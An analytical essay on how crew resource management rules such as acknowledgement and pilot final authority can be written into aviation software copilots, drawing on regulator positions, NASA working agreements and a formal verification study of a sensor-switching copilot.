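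A pilot can fairly be held responsible for a system's decision that she couldn't understand if she had good reason beforehand to rely on the system and a real chance to refuse. She usually can't establish that reason alone, because she didn't design or choose the software and can't test it during a flight. If the manufacturer and the airline haven't given her good reason to rely on it, holding her responsible assigns blame after an accident but does little to prevent one.

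### Regulators, standards bodies and unions

The ASTM paper leaves many of these questions open. Blanks and colleagues, who include people from companies developing delivery drones and self-flying air taxis, ask how the pilot in command can stay in command if automation is effectively the pilot flying. They also ask whether command has to happen in real time. An operator might decide before the flight which rules the aircraft may break in a given emergency, and the regulator could approve the list as a procedure. A person would then have decided on each deviation in advance, but only for emergencies that somebody had foreseen.

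EASA, the European aviation regulator, sorts AI systems by their relationship to the human user. Level 0 systems gather and analyse information with no link to decisions. Level 1 systems assist a person who decides. Level 2, which EASA (2024) introduced as "human-AI teaming", covers systems that make decisions or act automatically under human oversight. Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. A copilot that recommends a diversion and waits would fit Level 1, while one that starts the turn under the pilot's supervision would fit Level 2.

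EASA opened consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI in November 2025, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025). The proposal is meant to prepare for AI assistance and human-AI teaming, and EASA expects the rules to maintain the current level of safety while allowing innovation and efficiency. EASA (2026) went further in draft guidance on Level 3, where the human user may be somewhere else or not present at all. It took comments on the draft until 12 August. Blanks and colleagues quote an earlier EASA opinion that a human is always in command, and EASA will need to explain how that applies when no human is present.

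EASA has been more cautious about airliners. It commissioned a study of flights on which one pilot would be alone at the controls during the cruise while the other rested. The study, published in 2025, concluded that researchers could not sufficiently show that such flights would be as safe as today's two-pilot operations.

The FAA still holds the pilot in command responsible whatever the automation does, and it still requires at least two pilots on American airline flights. Pritchett also pointed to an FAA safety alert that encourages pilots to do more of the flying themselves, whereas engineers tend to automate as much as possible.

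Aircraft manufacturers, with support from some airlines, have proposed "extended minimum crew operations", which would leave one pilot alone at the controls for parts of a flight. The commercial reason is lower crew costs. The pilots' unions ALPA and IFALPA lead a campaign against the proposal, and the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined the campaign in December 2026. ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* quotes union leaders who call the proposal cost-cutting and argue that two pilots check each other's work, share the load in an emergency, and can each take over if the other falls ill.

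A pilots' union can have sound reasons for wanting two pilots on the flight deck even though it also has an interest in their jobs. ALPA's *Two Pilots on the Flight Deck Keep the Skies Safe* describes an Envoy Air flight in 2022 on which a captain became unresponsive at the controls. Software that can land an aircraft might deal with that emergency, but it would not replace the second pilot's check on the first. Poor teamwork contributed to many of the events Becker studied, but this doesn't show that the check fails, because his sample contains no flights on which the second pilot caught the mistake in time. Pritchett makes a similar point about pilot error, noting that technical malfunctions occur on roughly 20% of normal commercial flights and that pilots typically deal with them without anyone hearing about it.

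*Safety Starts With 2*, from the union federation ITF, also points out that today's first officers become captains by learning beside one. If software eventually took the first officer's seat, airlines would need another way to train the captains who are supposed to overrule it.

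## How are crew skills turned into rules for an automated teammate?

In 2018, NASA researchers proposed two ways to build crew skills into software. Two-way communication lets the pilot and the software exchange information, questions and reasons. A working agreement sets out in advance who does which task and when the software must ask the pilot. With these, a designer can turn much of CRM into requirements, although the researchers left open how software should get the attention of a pilot who isn't listening. The FAA, however, holds that artificial intelligence can't be part of CRM at all.

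### Two-way communication

Two airline pilots who have never met can form a crew and fly a complicated aircraft together almost immediately. In their proposal, CRM for Automated Teammates, Shively and colleagues attribute this to training. Both pilots have learned the same standard operating procedures, so each knows roughly what the other will do. CRM adds similar procedures for working with people. Software that joins the crew would likewise need a way to communicate with the pilot and procedures that both follow.

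Pilots and autopilots already have limited two-way communication. The pilot sets an altitude, and a display shows which altitude the autopilot is holding. The NASA proposal calls for a channel that also carries information that only one side has, such as the pilot's knowledge of local hospitals. The software should also show its confidence in a suggestion, so that the pilot can judge how much to rely on it.

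The researchers treat two-way communication as a design pattern, meaning a general solution that designers can reuse. An earlier paper by Shively, Brandt and colleagues, *Application of Human-Autonomy Teaming (HAT) Patterns to Reduced Crew Operations (RCO)*, applied such patterns to imagined flights with one pilot on board. In one, an airliner flying from San Francisco to Boston develops a fuel leak. The onboard software detects an imbalance and alerts the pilot and the airline's dispatcher on the ground. The pilot asks for a diagnosis, learns that the left tank is leaking, and tells the software to manage the fuel. It opens a valve and switches off the pumps on the right so that the engines draw on the left tank. The pilot and the dispatcher agree to divert, and the dispatcher's software plans a route. Once the pilot has inspected and accepted the route, the onboard software arranges it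 with air traffic control, but it changes course only when the pilot tells it to.

The researchers drew this as a diagram of who supervises, cooperates with or only informs whom. Nearly the same diagram fitted a flight that had to avoid a thunderstorm. It fitted less well when they imagined a pilot who turns towards the White House and ignores every warning. The software then has to overrule the pilot, which completely reverses their authority, but the diagram showed this only as a subtle change to one link. They concluded that authority might have to become an explicit part of the pattern, since a communication channel doesn't settle which side decides.

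### Working agreements

The proposal addresses that problem with working agreements, each of which combines a goal, the procedure for reaching it and a division of responsibility. People can write an agreement on the ground, where they have time to think, and the crew can call it up quickly in flight. Gutzwiller, Espinosa and colleagues (2017) had already proposed the idea as a design pattern in *A Design Pattern for Working Agreements in Human-Autonomy Teaming*.

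Responsibility can depend on conditions. In Shively and colleagues' example, the software follows a route on its own authority until it detects a possible hazard, and then must ask the pilot whether to continue.

In the fuel leak case, the pilot's order to manage the fuel amounts to a very loose agreement. The NASA group rated it at level nine on a standard scale of automation, where the software informs the pilot only if necessary. The software might not tell her that the left tank is losing fuel faster than the engines burn it. A tighter agreement could require the software to get her approval before opening the valve and to report the fuel in each tank every five minutes. The software would do the same job, but she would be more likely to notice a wrong diagnosis.

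There is little evidence yet that such agreements improve teamwork. *Designing Adjustable Work Agreements for Hybrid Intelligent Disaster Management*, a Dutch thesis, describes a simulated emergency response with 24 participants and concludes that using agreements to tailor the software's notifications and behaviour probably improves a team's performance on decisions that involve values. Thirteen participants were professional firefighters, but the other eleven were specialists in human-agent teaming, who were probably easier to convince.

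### What the skills would require of software

For decision making, Shively and colleagues list three abilities that software would need and that automation in 2018 typically lacked: assessing an option the pilot suggests, giving reasons for its own suggestions, and comparing options. They propose a scratch pad on which the pilot enters an option and gets back its predicted fuel use, arrival time and risk. When the software makes a suggestion, it should supply the same figures and show which alternatives it considered.

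The captain of Flight 173 expected to land with 4,000 pounds of fuel. If he had entered his plan on such a pad, it would have shown 2,000 at most. Giving reasons has become easier since 2018 because language models can produce a fluent explanation for almost anything. Designers now have to worry more about whether the explanation on the screen describes the calculation that produced the suggestion.

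Assertiveness becomes a list of conditions under which the software must alert the pilot or offer an alternative. These conditions are hard to write, and the software stays quiet in any situation they miss. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity*, argue that fixed thresholds usually trigger an alert too early or too late. They give the example of ice on a wing, which makes the lift uneven. The automation corrects for it without telling the crew until it nears the limit of what it can correct, and the crew then has to take over an aircraft already in trouble. An alert at the limit comes too late to help much, but alerts at every small correction would soon lead pilots to ignore them.

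A fuel warning set at a fixed quantity has the same problem. At the rate Flight 173 was burning fuel, 5,000 pounds would last about 23 minutes. A warning at that level would distract a crew that is five minutes from the runway and has permission to land, but it would leave a crew circling twenty minutes away with only about three minutes to spare. It would be more useful for the automated teammate to warn the crew when the aircraft no longer has enough fuel to reach the runway from its present position with ten minutes to spare.

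Software can adapt more easily than people, who are reluctant to abandon a plan they have begun. But it could easily propose changes too often, such as a new route whenever the wind shifts. NASA's remedy is an agreement that allows a proposal only when the difference in cost or risk is large enough, or that lets the software make small deviations by itself.

The pilot and the software have to monitor each other. The software would check whether the pilot completes tasks on time and plans far enough ahead, and might also track heart rate and gaze. The pilot needs to see the reasoning behind an alert and some sign that the software is still working properly. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, call this observability, meaning that people can see what the automation is doing and what it will do next. They pair it with directability, the ability to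 redirect the automation smoothly when a person sees a need to step in. The software lacks directability if the pilot can see a mistake coming but has to go through four menus to stop it.

Backup behaviour is awkward to automate. If the software detects that the pilot is under strain and takes over the radio, it has to notify her when she has little attention to spare. Shively and colleagues suggest letting the pilot start the change with a spoken command, a button or a dial. This keeps her aware of who is doing what, but it relies on her to notice that she is overloaded, which is part of a human colleague's job.

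Before a flight, the crew would have to brief the software too. Software can read a flight plan directly, but a pilot's worries about the weather or an unfamiliar airport are harder to convey. Shively and colleagues imagine a briefing screen where the crew would enter these concerns and set its working agreements. Either side could call for another briefing later, for example if the software detects that the pilot's actions no longer fit the plan. The software might also keep a profile of each pilot's preferences that is available at whichever station the pilot uses.

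A personal profile conflicts with one of the ten challenges. Klein and colleagues warn that the more a system adapts to its operator, the harder it is to predict, and the less willing the operator may be to adapt to it. Airline pilots can work with strangers because the procedures don't vary with the person in the other seat. A profile would probably be safer if it could change an alert's volume or a display's layout, but not the conditions that trigger an alert.

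The pilot keeps the leader's role, as Shively and colleagues expect a human to remain in command for the foreseeable future. A good captain knows what each crew member can and can't do, so a captain with a software copilot will probably need extensive training in its limits.

### Getting the pilot's attention

All of these skills depend on the pilot taking in the information the software gives her. Shively and colleagues ask, but don't answer, how automation could give a metaphorical "touch on the shoulder" to a partner who isn't listening. Human crews change their tone of voice, use a standard phrase or actually touch the other person. The researchers expect only some of these methods to carry over to machines. They cite findings that the way a message is delivered affects whether operators accept it, but say the subject needs more work.

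Before the software can choose a method, it has to detect that the pilot isn't listening, which is itself difficult. Klein and colleagues describe an army exercise in which an important event appeared on a large shared display, but the brigade commander couldn't tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he called the man to make sure. The commander also knew which officer needed the information and thought it important enough to interrupt him.

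A software copilot would need to make the same judgement with less information. A pilot who doesn't answer may have missed the message, heard it while busy with the radio, or dismissed it as wrong. An eye tracker could show that the pilot looked at the warning, but people often look at things without taking them in. The software could require a spoken reply every time, but each reply takes time and attention. Klein and colleagues list controlling such demands as one of their ten challenges. They also say that the machine should fit the operator's needs rather than the other way round.

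### A working agreement for a route change

The agreement below and its numbers are invented for illustration. An airliner is cruising with one pilot and a software copilot, and a thunderstorm is growing near its route.

| Part of the agreement | Terms |
|---|---|
| Goal | Stay at least 20 nautical miles from the storm and land with the fuel reserve the airline requires. |
| When it applies | From the start of the cruise until the descent begins. |
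| What the software does alone | It flies the cleared route, watches the weather and works out alternatives. It does not change the route, altitude or speed. |
| When the software must ask | The current plan no longer meets the goal, or the controller refuses or changes a route. The software does not interrupt to offer a saving of less than five minutes. |
| What the software must show | At least two options, each with its distance from the storm, arrival time and fuel at landing. The pilot can enter an option of her own and get the same figures. |
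| What the pilot does | She chooses an option and asks the controller for clearance. |
| What counts as "message received" | Any reply, including "roger", "stand by" or a button press. The software stops repeating the alert and changes nothing else. |
| What counts as approval | After the controller has cleared the route, the pilot names it and gives the order: "Fly route B." "OK", a nod and silence do not count. |
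| How the software confirms | It reads back the route and the first heading: "Route B, left to 040." It starts the turn when the pilot answers "Correct". |
| When approval ends | The clearance changes, or the route no longer meets the goal. The software then has to ask again. |
| How the pilot stops it | She says "cancel" or takes the controls. The software confirms that it has stopped. |

NASA's thunderstorm case shows why the agreement needs a rule for a refused route. The pilot asks the controller for a modified route, and the controller refuses because the aircraft now has to arrive six minutes later. The software offers two ways to delay the arrival. Flying more slowly would save fuel, but the storm might move or grow before the aircraft passes it. Circling after passing the storm would burn more fuel, with less risk of another detour. The pilot chooses to circle, obtains clearance and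 tells the software to carry it out. Without a clear rule, a programmer might have treated a lower speed as a minor adjustment to her chosen route, and the software would have made a decision about the storm that the pilot should have made.

The agreement also distinguishes "I heard you" from "do it". An ambiguous "OK", like the one after the take-off from Atlanta, would stop the alert but could never make the automation turn the aircraft. The pilot therefore has to say a few extra words at a moment when they may be busy.

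In this arrangement, which researchers call management by consent, the automation proposes an action and waits for approval. Under management by exception, it acts unless the human objects. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, describes a digital assistant for control towers that does repetitive tasks unless the controller vetoes them. Management by exception saves much talk, but a controller who misses a message has in effect approved the action. For a route change in cruise, where the crew usually has minutes to decide, waiting for consent seems worth the extra time, though the arrangement doesn't provide for a pilot who is unable to answer.

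It also has the usual problem with thresholds, since a storm 21 miles away can be more dangerous than one 19 miles away if the farther storm is moving towards the aircraft. Someone has to choose the numbers, and the pilot has to know them well enough to recognise when they don't suit the situation.

### Changing the software or training the pilot

Shively and colleagues recommend that designers build CRM research into automation and that airlines cover automated teammates in their CRM courses. An airline could also leave the software unchanged and only teach pilots to manage it better.

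*Deficits in Cognitive Resilience of Commercial Pilots* (Miller and Holley, 2023) proposes adding a skill called Digital Flight Deck Management to those that CRM courses already teach. The proposal gives new duties only to the pilots, not to the automation. When automation fails or behaves unexpectedly, pilots would identify the error, establish whether they know its cause, and divide the work so that nobody becomes overloaded. Crews would practise this in the simulator, for example with a jammed GPS signal.

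Their evidence supports it only in part. They count 197 accidents involving US airlines between 2011 and 2021 and attribute 12 of them, including three of the seven fatal ones, mainly to errors with computer information or automation. Three of seven is a large share, but seven accidents is a very small sample. They also compared 50 pilot reports about GPS malfunctions from March 2018 with 50 from March 2022. Genuine failures that affected the flight rose from 9 to 36, and 24 of the 36 involved jamming. In the abstract, they call this an increase of "as much as 72%" in incidents with computer and automation errors, but 72% is the share of the 2022 reports that involved genuine failures. Two batches of equal size can't show whether such incidents became more common overall. Jamming comes from outside the aircraft, so the figures are a good reason to prepare pilots for losing GPS, but a weaker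 reason to teach them to work with automation as a team.

Miller and Holley also discuss the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which a faulty sensor caused an automatic system to push the nose down and many simultaneous warnings overwhelmed the crews. Better training might have helped the pilots, but the crashes are at least as good an argument for changing the system. If it had clearly shown what it was doing and which sensor it was relying on, the crews would have had less to work out.

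Another advantage of software rules over training is that a program can require pilots to verify flight computer entries on every flight, a step many trained pilots skip. The program can't make them look carefully before answering, so training is still necessary for that, and for the many aircraft whose automation nobody will redesign.

### Can software be a crew member?

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* states, under the heading "Avoid Personification", that AI can't be part of CRM or be a copilot, although it can perform autopilot functions and affect the crew's duties. The FAA's first reason is that talking about software as a person blurs who is responsible for safety, when the designer and developer are responsible for the system's performance. The second is that it suggests to pilots that software will fail the way a person does. A captain can see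 a tired first officer getting slower and making more slips, but software may work perfectly until it meets a situation outside its design and then produce nonsense while appearing to work normally.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the word "teammate" on similar grounds. In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his book *Human-Centered AI*, he argues that computers are never legally or morally liable or accountable. He adds that designers who try to imitate a colleague fail to use what computers do best. One team built a rescue robot that described its camera images to the operator in text messages, although the operator would have learned more, and faster, from the images themselves. A software copilot that reads out the distance to five airports would make the same mistake if it could show them on a map.

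Shneiderman also quotes Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass, who concluded that "robots fail as teammates". They argued that the label leads people to expect a human teammate's abilities and to react badly when the robot lacks them. In an earlier experiment by Nass, Fogg and Moon, reported in *Can computers be teammates?*, people who were told that they and a computer depended on each other came to see it as part of their team, thought its information was of higher quality, and conformed to it more. This is worrying for a cockpit because the word "teammate" could make a captain more inclined to accept a bad diversion, which would weaken the checking between crew members that CRM was designed to strengthen.

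Klein and colleagues set demanding conditions for an automated team player. They argue that people who work together enter into a Basic Compact, usually without saying so. They agree to pursue shared goals, to put some of their own aside, to correct misunderstandings when they notice them, and to give a signal before they drop out. In 2004 Klein and colleagues saw no existing or foreseeable automation that could enter fully into such a compact. They thought machines might one day be teammates in the way a young child or a novice can be, with a literal-minded grasp of language and little feeling for nuance. Part of that description no longer fits language models, which cope well with loosely worded requests. But a program that handles language well may still not meet the terms of the compact. If it loses a data feed, for example, it will give no warning unless its designers made it do so.

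A designer can accept most of these objections and still write the route agreement, because its terms concern only what the software does. An engineer can test a term by saying "OK" to the software and seeing whether the aircraft turns, without deciding whether the software is a colleague. The agreement also gives the critics much of what they ask for, since Shneiderman wants devices that people control, and Klein's group wants agents that people can predict and direct. The FAA could require every line of the table without calling the software a crew member. Its roadmap already says that problems between people and automation should count as ordinary human factors problems unless AI adds a new risk.

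Turning crew skills into rules works well when the rules restrict the software, such as making it wait for approval before a turn. It works less well for acknowledgement, because repeating a message is weaker evidence of understanding when a machine does it. When a first officer repeats "runway closed at Portland", the captain can be fairly confident that she won't suggest landing there. A program can repeat the sentence perfectly while its route planner goes on using Portland. So the rule for software has to require more than a readback. It could require the software to show what the message changed: "Portland removed. Nearest suitable airport is now Seattle, 25 minutes." If Portland is still on the list, the pilot can see that the planner didn't use the message.

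Rules of behaviour cannot supply the knowledge behind a good objection. A first officer may speak up because the captain sounds unlike himself, or because she remembers a bad landing at the same airport, though nobody wrote a rule for either case. She is also on board, could lose her licence and will have to explain herself afterwards. If a software copilot stays silent when it should have spoken, investigators can question only the people who designed, approved or bought it.

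Calling a system a teammate reveals little about how it behaves. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) cites a review by Hughes and Habli of 53 experiments on human-AI teams, in which nearly half of the supposed teammates were closer to assistants. These systems did their part only after the user started the exchange. A first officer who spoke only when spoken to would fail at assertiveness, so results from such experiments may not apply to an automated copilot that has to raise an alarm. Bruni et al., who build these systems, find the argument over tools and teammates "quite sterile" and suggest "sidekick" instead. A new word seems unlikely to help much, since a designer would still have to specify when the system may interrupt.

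Regulators disagree about whether pilots can negotiate with an AI system, as well as about what to call it. EASA describes its Level 2 as "human-AI cooperation and collaboration", and the upper half of that level includes systems that take the initiative and negotiate with people. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* places the critical step here, between software that completes tasks on demand and software that can start them. A prototype from the same project helps a crew choose a new destination by weighing fuel, runway length and passengers' connections, and the crew negotiates with it to reach the best solution. The FAA, by contrast, wants pilots to understand that an AI system is "not another human with whom they can reason or negotiate".

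A captain might reject the first airport the software proposes because the passengers would be stranded there overnight, and the software would then propose another. In a negotiation between two people, a first officer who still preferred the first airport could say so. The captain would be mistaken to take the software's new proposal as agreement, because the software may only have repeated the calculation with one airport removed.

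## How were the two rules built into a software copilot and verified?

Bhattacharyya and colleagues wrote a software copilot that tells the pilot about a faulty sensor, waits for an answer, and lets the pilot's answer determine which sensor the aircraft uses. They then proved that a combined model of the pilot and the software has nine safety properties, assuming the pilot answers every alert. When several of the same researchers later dropped that assumption, one of the most important properties no longer held.

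### A faulty GPS and a blocked landing pad

The avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace led the project for NASA from 2021 to 2023. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, 2025) describes the imagined service as short passenger flights between the countryside and a city centre, with an airline-qualified pilot on board. The aircraft is an AW609, whose rotors tilt so that it can take off like a helicopter and cruise like an aeroplane.

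The aircraft works out its position in three ways. GPS uses satellite signals, lidar measures distances with laser pulses, and an inertial measurement unit (IMU) tracks the aircraft's movements. In the first scenario, tall buildings interfere with the satellite signals, and the GPS position drifts away from the other two estimates. The software detects the difference, calculates the position from lidar and the IMU, and alerts the pilot that GPS is unreliable. The pilot can accept or reject this assessment.

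In the second scenario, the pilot is preparing to land, sees a damaged vehicle on the pad and calls off the landing. This brings up a checklist, in which the software reminds the pilot that GPS is unreliable and shows the correct position. It then offers the best alternative landing site and a route, with its reasoning. The pilot acknowledges the position, and either accepts the site or asks for others and picks one.

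Bhattacharyya and colleagues chose these scenarios so that the software detects a problem first in one and the pilot does in the other. The pilot makes the decision in both. The reminder also has a practical use in the second scenario, because a pilot who had not taken in the GPS warning might judge the new route from the wrong starting point.

### From crew rules to contracts

The researchers derived the software's requirements from crew resource management. The software can detect an unreliable sensor, so the acknowledgement rule requires it to tell the pilot and get an answer. Under the rule of final authority, the pilot's answer determines whether the sensor changes. The interface therefore needs a warning and two replies, "agree" and "disagree".

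In this design, replying "Agree" both acknowledges the warning and authorises the switch. Using one reply for both simplifies the logic, but a pilot in the middle of a radio call has no way to say "I heard you, give me a minute" and has to decide about the switch in order to acknowledge the warning.

The researchers next wrote the requirements in a form that a computer could check. They described the team in AADL, a standard language for laying out the parts of an embedded computer system and the information that passes between them. Their model has separate components for the software, the pilot, the three sensors and the device that detects weight on the wheels.

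They then used an add-on called AGREE to attach a contract of assumptions and guarantees to each component. Loonwerks' download page, *Assume-Guarantee REasoning Environment (AGREE)*, explains that assumptions describe the conditions a component needs from its surroundings, and guarantees describe what the component will do if those conditions hold. The tool checks whether the components' guarantees together imply a property of the whole system. Engineers can therefore check the design of the team first and deal with the inner workings of each component later.

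Bhattacharyya and colleagues concede that nobody can impose a contract on a human being, so the pilot's guarantees only record the behaviour the researchers expect. The interface can enforce some of that behaviour, for example by greying out the button for aborting a landing when the aircraft isn't landing, but it can't make the pilot answer an alert.

The model runs in discrete steps. If *t* is the current step and *t* − 1 the one before, the pilot's contract for each sensor is:

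> The pilot replies "agree" or "disagree" at *t* if, and only if, the software reported the sensor unreliable at *t* − 1.

The software's contract is:

> If the software recommended a sensor at *t* − 1 and the pilot replies "agree" at *t* to the report about the sensor in use, the recommended sensor comes into use at *t*. Otherwise, the sensor in use stays the same.

From these contracts, the researchers wanted to prove the following property of the team:

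> If the sensor in use at *t* is unreliable, then the pilot disagreed at *t*, or the sensor was still reliable at *t* − 1, or no reliable sensor was available at *t* − 1.

The word "otherwise" covers several situations. The software keeps the current sensor if the pilot disagrees, if there is no good replacement, or if the pilot says nothing.

The words "only if" in the pilot's contract also mean that, in the model, she can't comment on a sensor until the software has reported it. The software monitors the sensors and the pilot checks its conclusion. Even if she looked out of the window and saw that GPS had put the aircraft on the wrong side of a river, she couldn't be the first to report the error.

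### A GPS fault, step by step

The table follows the contracts through a GPS fault. The choice of lidar as the replacement is only an example.

| Step | If the pilot agrees | If the pilot disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three positions match. GPS is in use. | The same. |
| 2 | The GPS position drifts. The software reports GPS unreliable and recommends lidar. GPS stays in use. | The same. |
| 3 | The pilot replies "agree". Lidar comes into use. | The pilot replies "disagree". GPS stays in use. |
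| 4 | Lidar stays in use. | GPS is still unreliable, so the pilot has to reply again. If she now agrees, lidar comes into use. |

Read literally, the pilot's contract requires a reply at every step while GPS is unreliable, even after the switch to lidar. A selector left in the "disagree" position would satisfy this, but a pilot answering aloud would have to keep repeating herself.

AGREE proves the team property automatically, but the main argument is short enough to follow by hand. Suppose GPS is in use but unreliable at steps 3 and 4, and lidar is available as a reliable replacement at step 3. The software reports the fault at step 3, so the pilot must reply at step 4. If she agreed, lidar would come into use at step 4. GPS is still in use, so she must have disagreed, which is one of the three explanations the property allows. The argument works only because the pilot is certain to reply.

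Two more of the nine properties state the authority rule. If the pilot agrees that the current sensor is unreliable and the software has recommended another, the aircraft switches to the recommended one. If the pilot disagrees, the sensor doesn't change. Another property prevents the software from recommending a change while the current sensor is working, and another requires the sensor in use to be one of those on board. The property that the pilot answers alerts repeats a requirement in the pilot's contract.

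The remaining three properties, one for each sensor, rule out that sensor being the only reliable one. They hold because the software counts a sensor as reliable if its position is within a certain margin of at least one other sensor's, where the margin depends on height above the ground. A match always involves two sensors, so there can never be exactly one reliable sensor.

This method fails when two sensors have the same error, because they agree with each other and the correct one looks faulty. Something similar happened on the flight from LaGuardia, where two of the three crew members had misheard the heading. If lidar and the IMU were both wrong, only the pilot's right to disagree would keep the correct GPS position in use. This is a good argument for the authority rule, as long as the pilot can independently tell where she is.

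### Checking the program itself

The proof about the team assumes that the software meets its contract, so the researchers still had to show that it did. They had written the program in Soar, a system for building software that chooses its actions by applying if-then rules to the current situation. Soar dates from the early 1980s, and its structure was inspired by the human mind, according to *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022). Its rules also resemble statements in formal logic, which mattered more for verification. For example, one rule proposes the take-off action if the aircraft is in vertical flight and the throttle is below 0.9.

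A second program, written in Java, did most of the calculations, such as finding routes over less populated areas. It also connected the Soar program to X-Plane, the flight simulator in which the researchers tried out both scenarios.

They then built a translator that converts Soar rules into input for nuXmv, a model checker. Unlike an ordinary test, which runs a program on selected cases, a model checker covers every situation the modelled program can reach. It either confirms that a property holds or produces a counterexample, a sequence of steps leading to a violation. The researchers ran 24 queries for the unreliable sensor and 26 for the aborted landing. The shortest query took 6 execution steps and the longest took 140.

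One query tested the authority rule by checking that the program does not switch sensors until a sensor's error is over the limit and the pilot has agreed. The model checker confirmed this, but Bhattacharyya and colleagues say that the query captures the intent of the software's contract without matching it exactly. "Until" applies only to the first switch, so the program could make a second one without consent and still satisfy the query. In the standard logic, "A until B" also requires that B eventually happens, so a flight on which the pilot never agreed would fail the query. Since the query passed, either the model always included an agreement or the published formula simplifies the one they ran.

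The other queries also vary in strength. One kind sets a real constraint by requiring that whenever the GPS error goes over the limit, the program eventually marks the sensor as unreliable. Another kind has the form "at some point, if A is true, then B is true", which any moment when A is false satisfies. The total of fifty is therefore a poor measure of how much the researchers established.

The model checker also needed facts about the aircraft, which the researchers took from the simulator. Without them, it produced one counterexample in which the aircraft stayed on the ground at full throttle, and another in which the sensors went wrong and recovered before the program had diagnosed the fault. The first case is physically impossible, so excluding it made sense. The second is quite plausible for an aircraft that flies between tall buildings and may lose and regain its GPS position within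 moments. If the added facts also excluded the second case, the verification did not cover something that could happen on an ordinary flight.

### The errors they found

Simulation and verification together exposed nine errors. Five were in the program's design, two came from the translator, one was in the software's requirements, and one was in the behaviour expected of the pilot.

The most serious problem for the two rules was that the Soar program had no rule for handling the pilot's "agree" or "disagree". The Java program handled the reply instead, so a demonstration in the simulator could have looked normal even though the program being verified did not use the pilot's answer. The Soar program also presented information after an aborted landing but had no rule for responding to the pilot's choice of a landing site.

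The program also did not check whether the replacement sensor was reliable before it recommended a switch. The contract required this check, and the researchers discovered the omission when they compared the contracts with the program. Even with the final say, a pilot could have accepted the recommendation and exchanged a bad GPS position for a bad lidar position. To prevent such omissions, the researchers proposed a systematic method for turning contracts into code.

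Even a program that follows the contract can switch to a bad sensor, because the sensor it recommended a step earlier may have failed since. The team property allows this if the sensor has only just become unreliable.

The error in the modelled pilot's expected behaviour was that the pilot chose a landing site one step after the options were ready, which was too late. Researchers can correct this in the model by editing a line, but in an aircraft they would have to give the pilot more time.

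Bhattacharyya and colleagues also describe a problem caused by delay, separate from the nine errors. A command from the Soar program took a moment to reach the Java program and take effect. Until then, the conditions for issuing the command were still true, so the Soar program issued it again. The researchers solved this by storing a copy of each command and blocking repeats until the command had taken effect.

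The two programs needed, in effect, their own acknowledgement rule. Crew members learn to repeat a message that gets no answer. This works well for information such as "Fuel is five thousand pounds," which does no harm when repeated. But if a program repeats "turn ten degrees left" because the first command is slow to take effect, the aircraft may turn twenty degrees.

The remaining errors were more routine. One rule applied when the throttle was below 0.9 and another when it was above, but neither applied at exactly 0.9, and the throttle then went past its maximum. After an aborted landing, the program didn't reset the setting that had triggered it. Misplaced parentheses affected which sensor the software recommended. The translator wrongly included an internal Soar variable and declared some variables as whole numbers although the program used them as decimals.

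Because of one wrong declaration, for the air brake, the model checker proved every property that should have failed. The researchers noticed because the proofs came back immediately. Anyone who uses a model checker should also give it some statements known to be false, because a mistake in the model can make almost anything provable.

### What the proofs leave out

In this model, the pilot answers every alert exactly one step later. The proof therefore doesn't cover missed alerts or late replies, even though crews adopted the acknowledgement rule because people miss messages.

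In *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, Wang and Pinto (2023) explain that verifying a system that includes people requires models of the machine, its environment and the human. Engineers can describe the machine because they designed it, and can usually describe the environment from knowledge of the field. People are considerably harder to model, which is a common difficulty in this kind of verification. Wang and Pinto also point out that traditional safety analysis includes the operator only as someone who deals with hazards, although operators can fail too.

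Aircraft certification relies on similar expectations. According to Neogi and colleagues, the standard hazard analysis requires engineers to describe how they expect a crew to respond to each failure. The 737 MAX crashes showed how badly wrong such expectations can be, and regulators then asked the standards committees to address the problem. The industry still has no established best practice for validating expected crew responses. Bhattacharyya and colleagues wrote their assumption as a line of logic, so someone could easily remove it later and check the effect.

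A pilot who answers promptly can also be wrong. Suppose GPS is off by a city block while lidar and the IMU are correct, and the pilot replies "disagree" because the map looks normal to her. GPS then stays in use for as long as she keeps disagreeing. This satisfies the team property, because her disagreement is one of the permitted explanations, and no other property limits the size or duration of the error. The authority rule requires this behaviour. A human first officer could point at a landmark, raise her voice or, in an extreme case, take the controls, but under the contracts the software can only report the fault again.

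The contracts and the program, which the researchers developed in parallel, also didn't match. For example, the contracts depend on a recommended sensor, but the Soar program had no equivalent. The contracts also refer to values from the previous step, which are awkward to express in nuXmv. The researchers therefore checked the closest equivalent they could find for each contract. They concluded that it would be better to write the contracts first, build the program from them, and keep the two consistent as they change.

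The study includes an interface for a human pilot but reports no experiment with pilots, so it doesn't show whether they would catch more faults with this copilot or simply agree with its recommendations. Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite a survey in which most pilots wanted automation to follow CRM rules, but this preference is not evidence of better performance. *Challenges, Research, and Opportunities for Human–Machine Teaming in Aviation* (Graydon, Holbrook and colleagues, 2025) still lists the performance of the whole team among the subjects that need research, along with what makes communication between people and machines clear and timely.

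Two other university teams in the same NASA programme worked on finding situations that a model omits. A group at Iowa State University concluded that engineers can't trust a model-based safety proof if the model leaves out a dangerous scenario, and it developed a method for finding such omissions before verification begins. Researchers at MIT extended an existing form of hazard analysis to look for unsafe combinations of human and machine actions, including those involving gaps, overlaps and transfers of authority. For the software copilot, an analyst might ask what happens if the pilot changes the sensor by hand just as the software changes it, a case the 2021 contracts don't cover.

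### A pilot who doesn't answer

In 2021, Bhattacharyya and colleagues planned to study a pilot who is too busy to respond to an alert. Davis reports in *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* that the project later analysed delayed responses. The project used AMASE, an extension of AGREE that lets engineers insert faults into a model and check which properties still hold.

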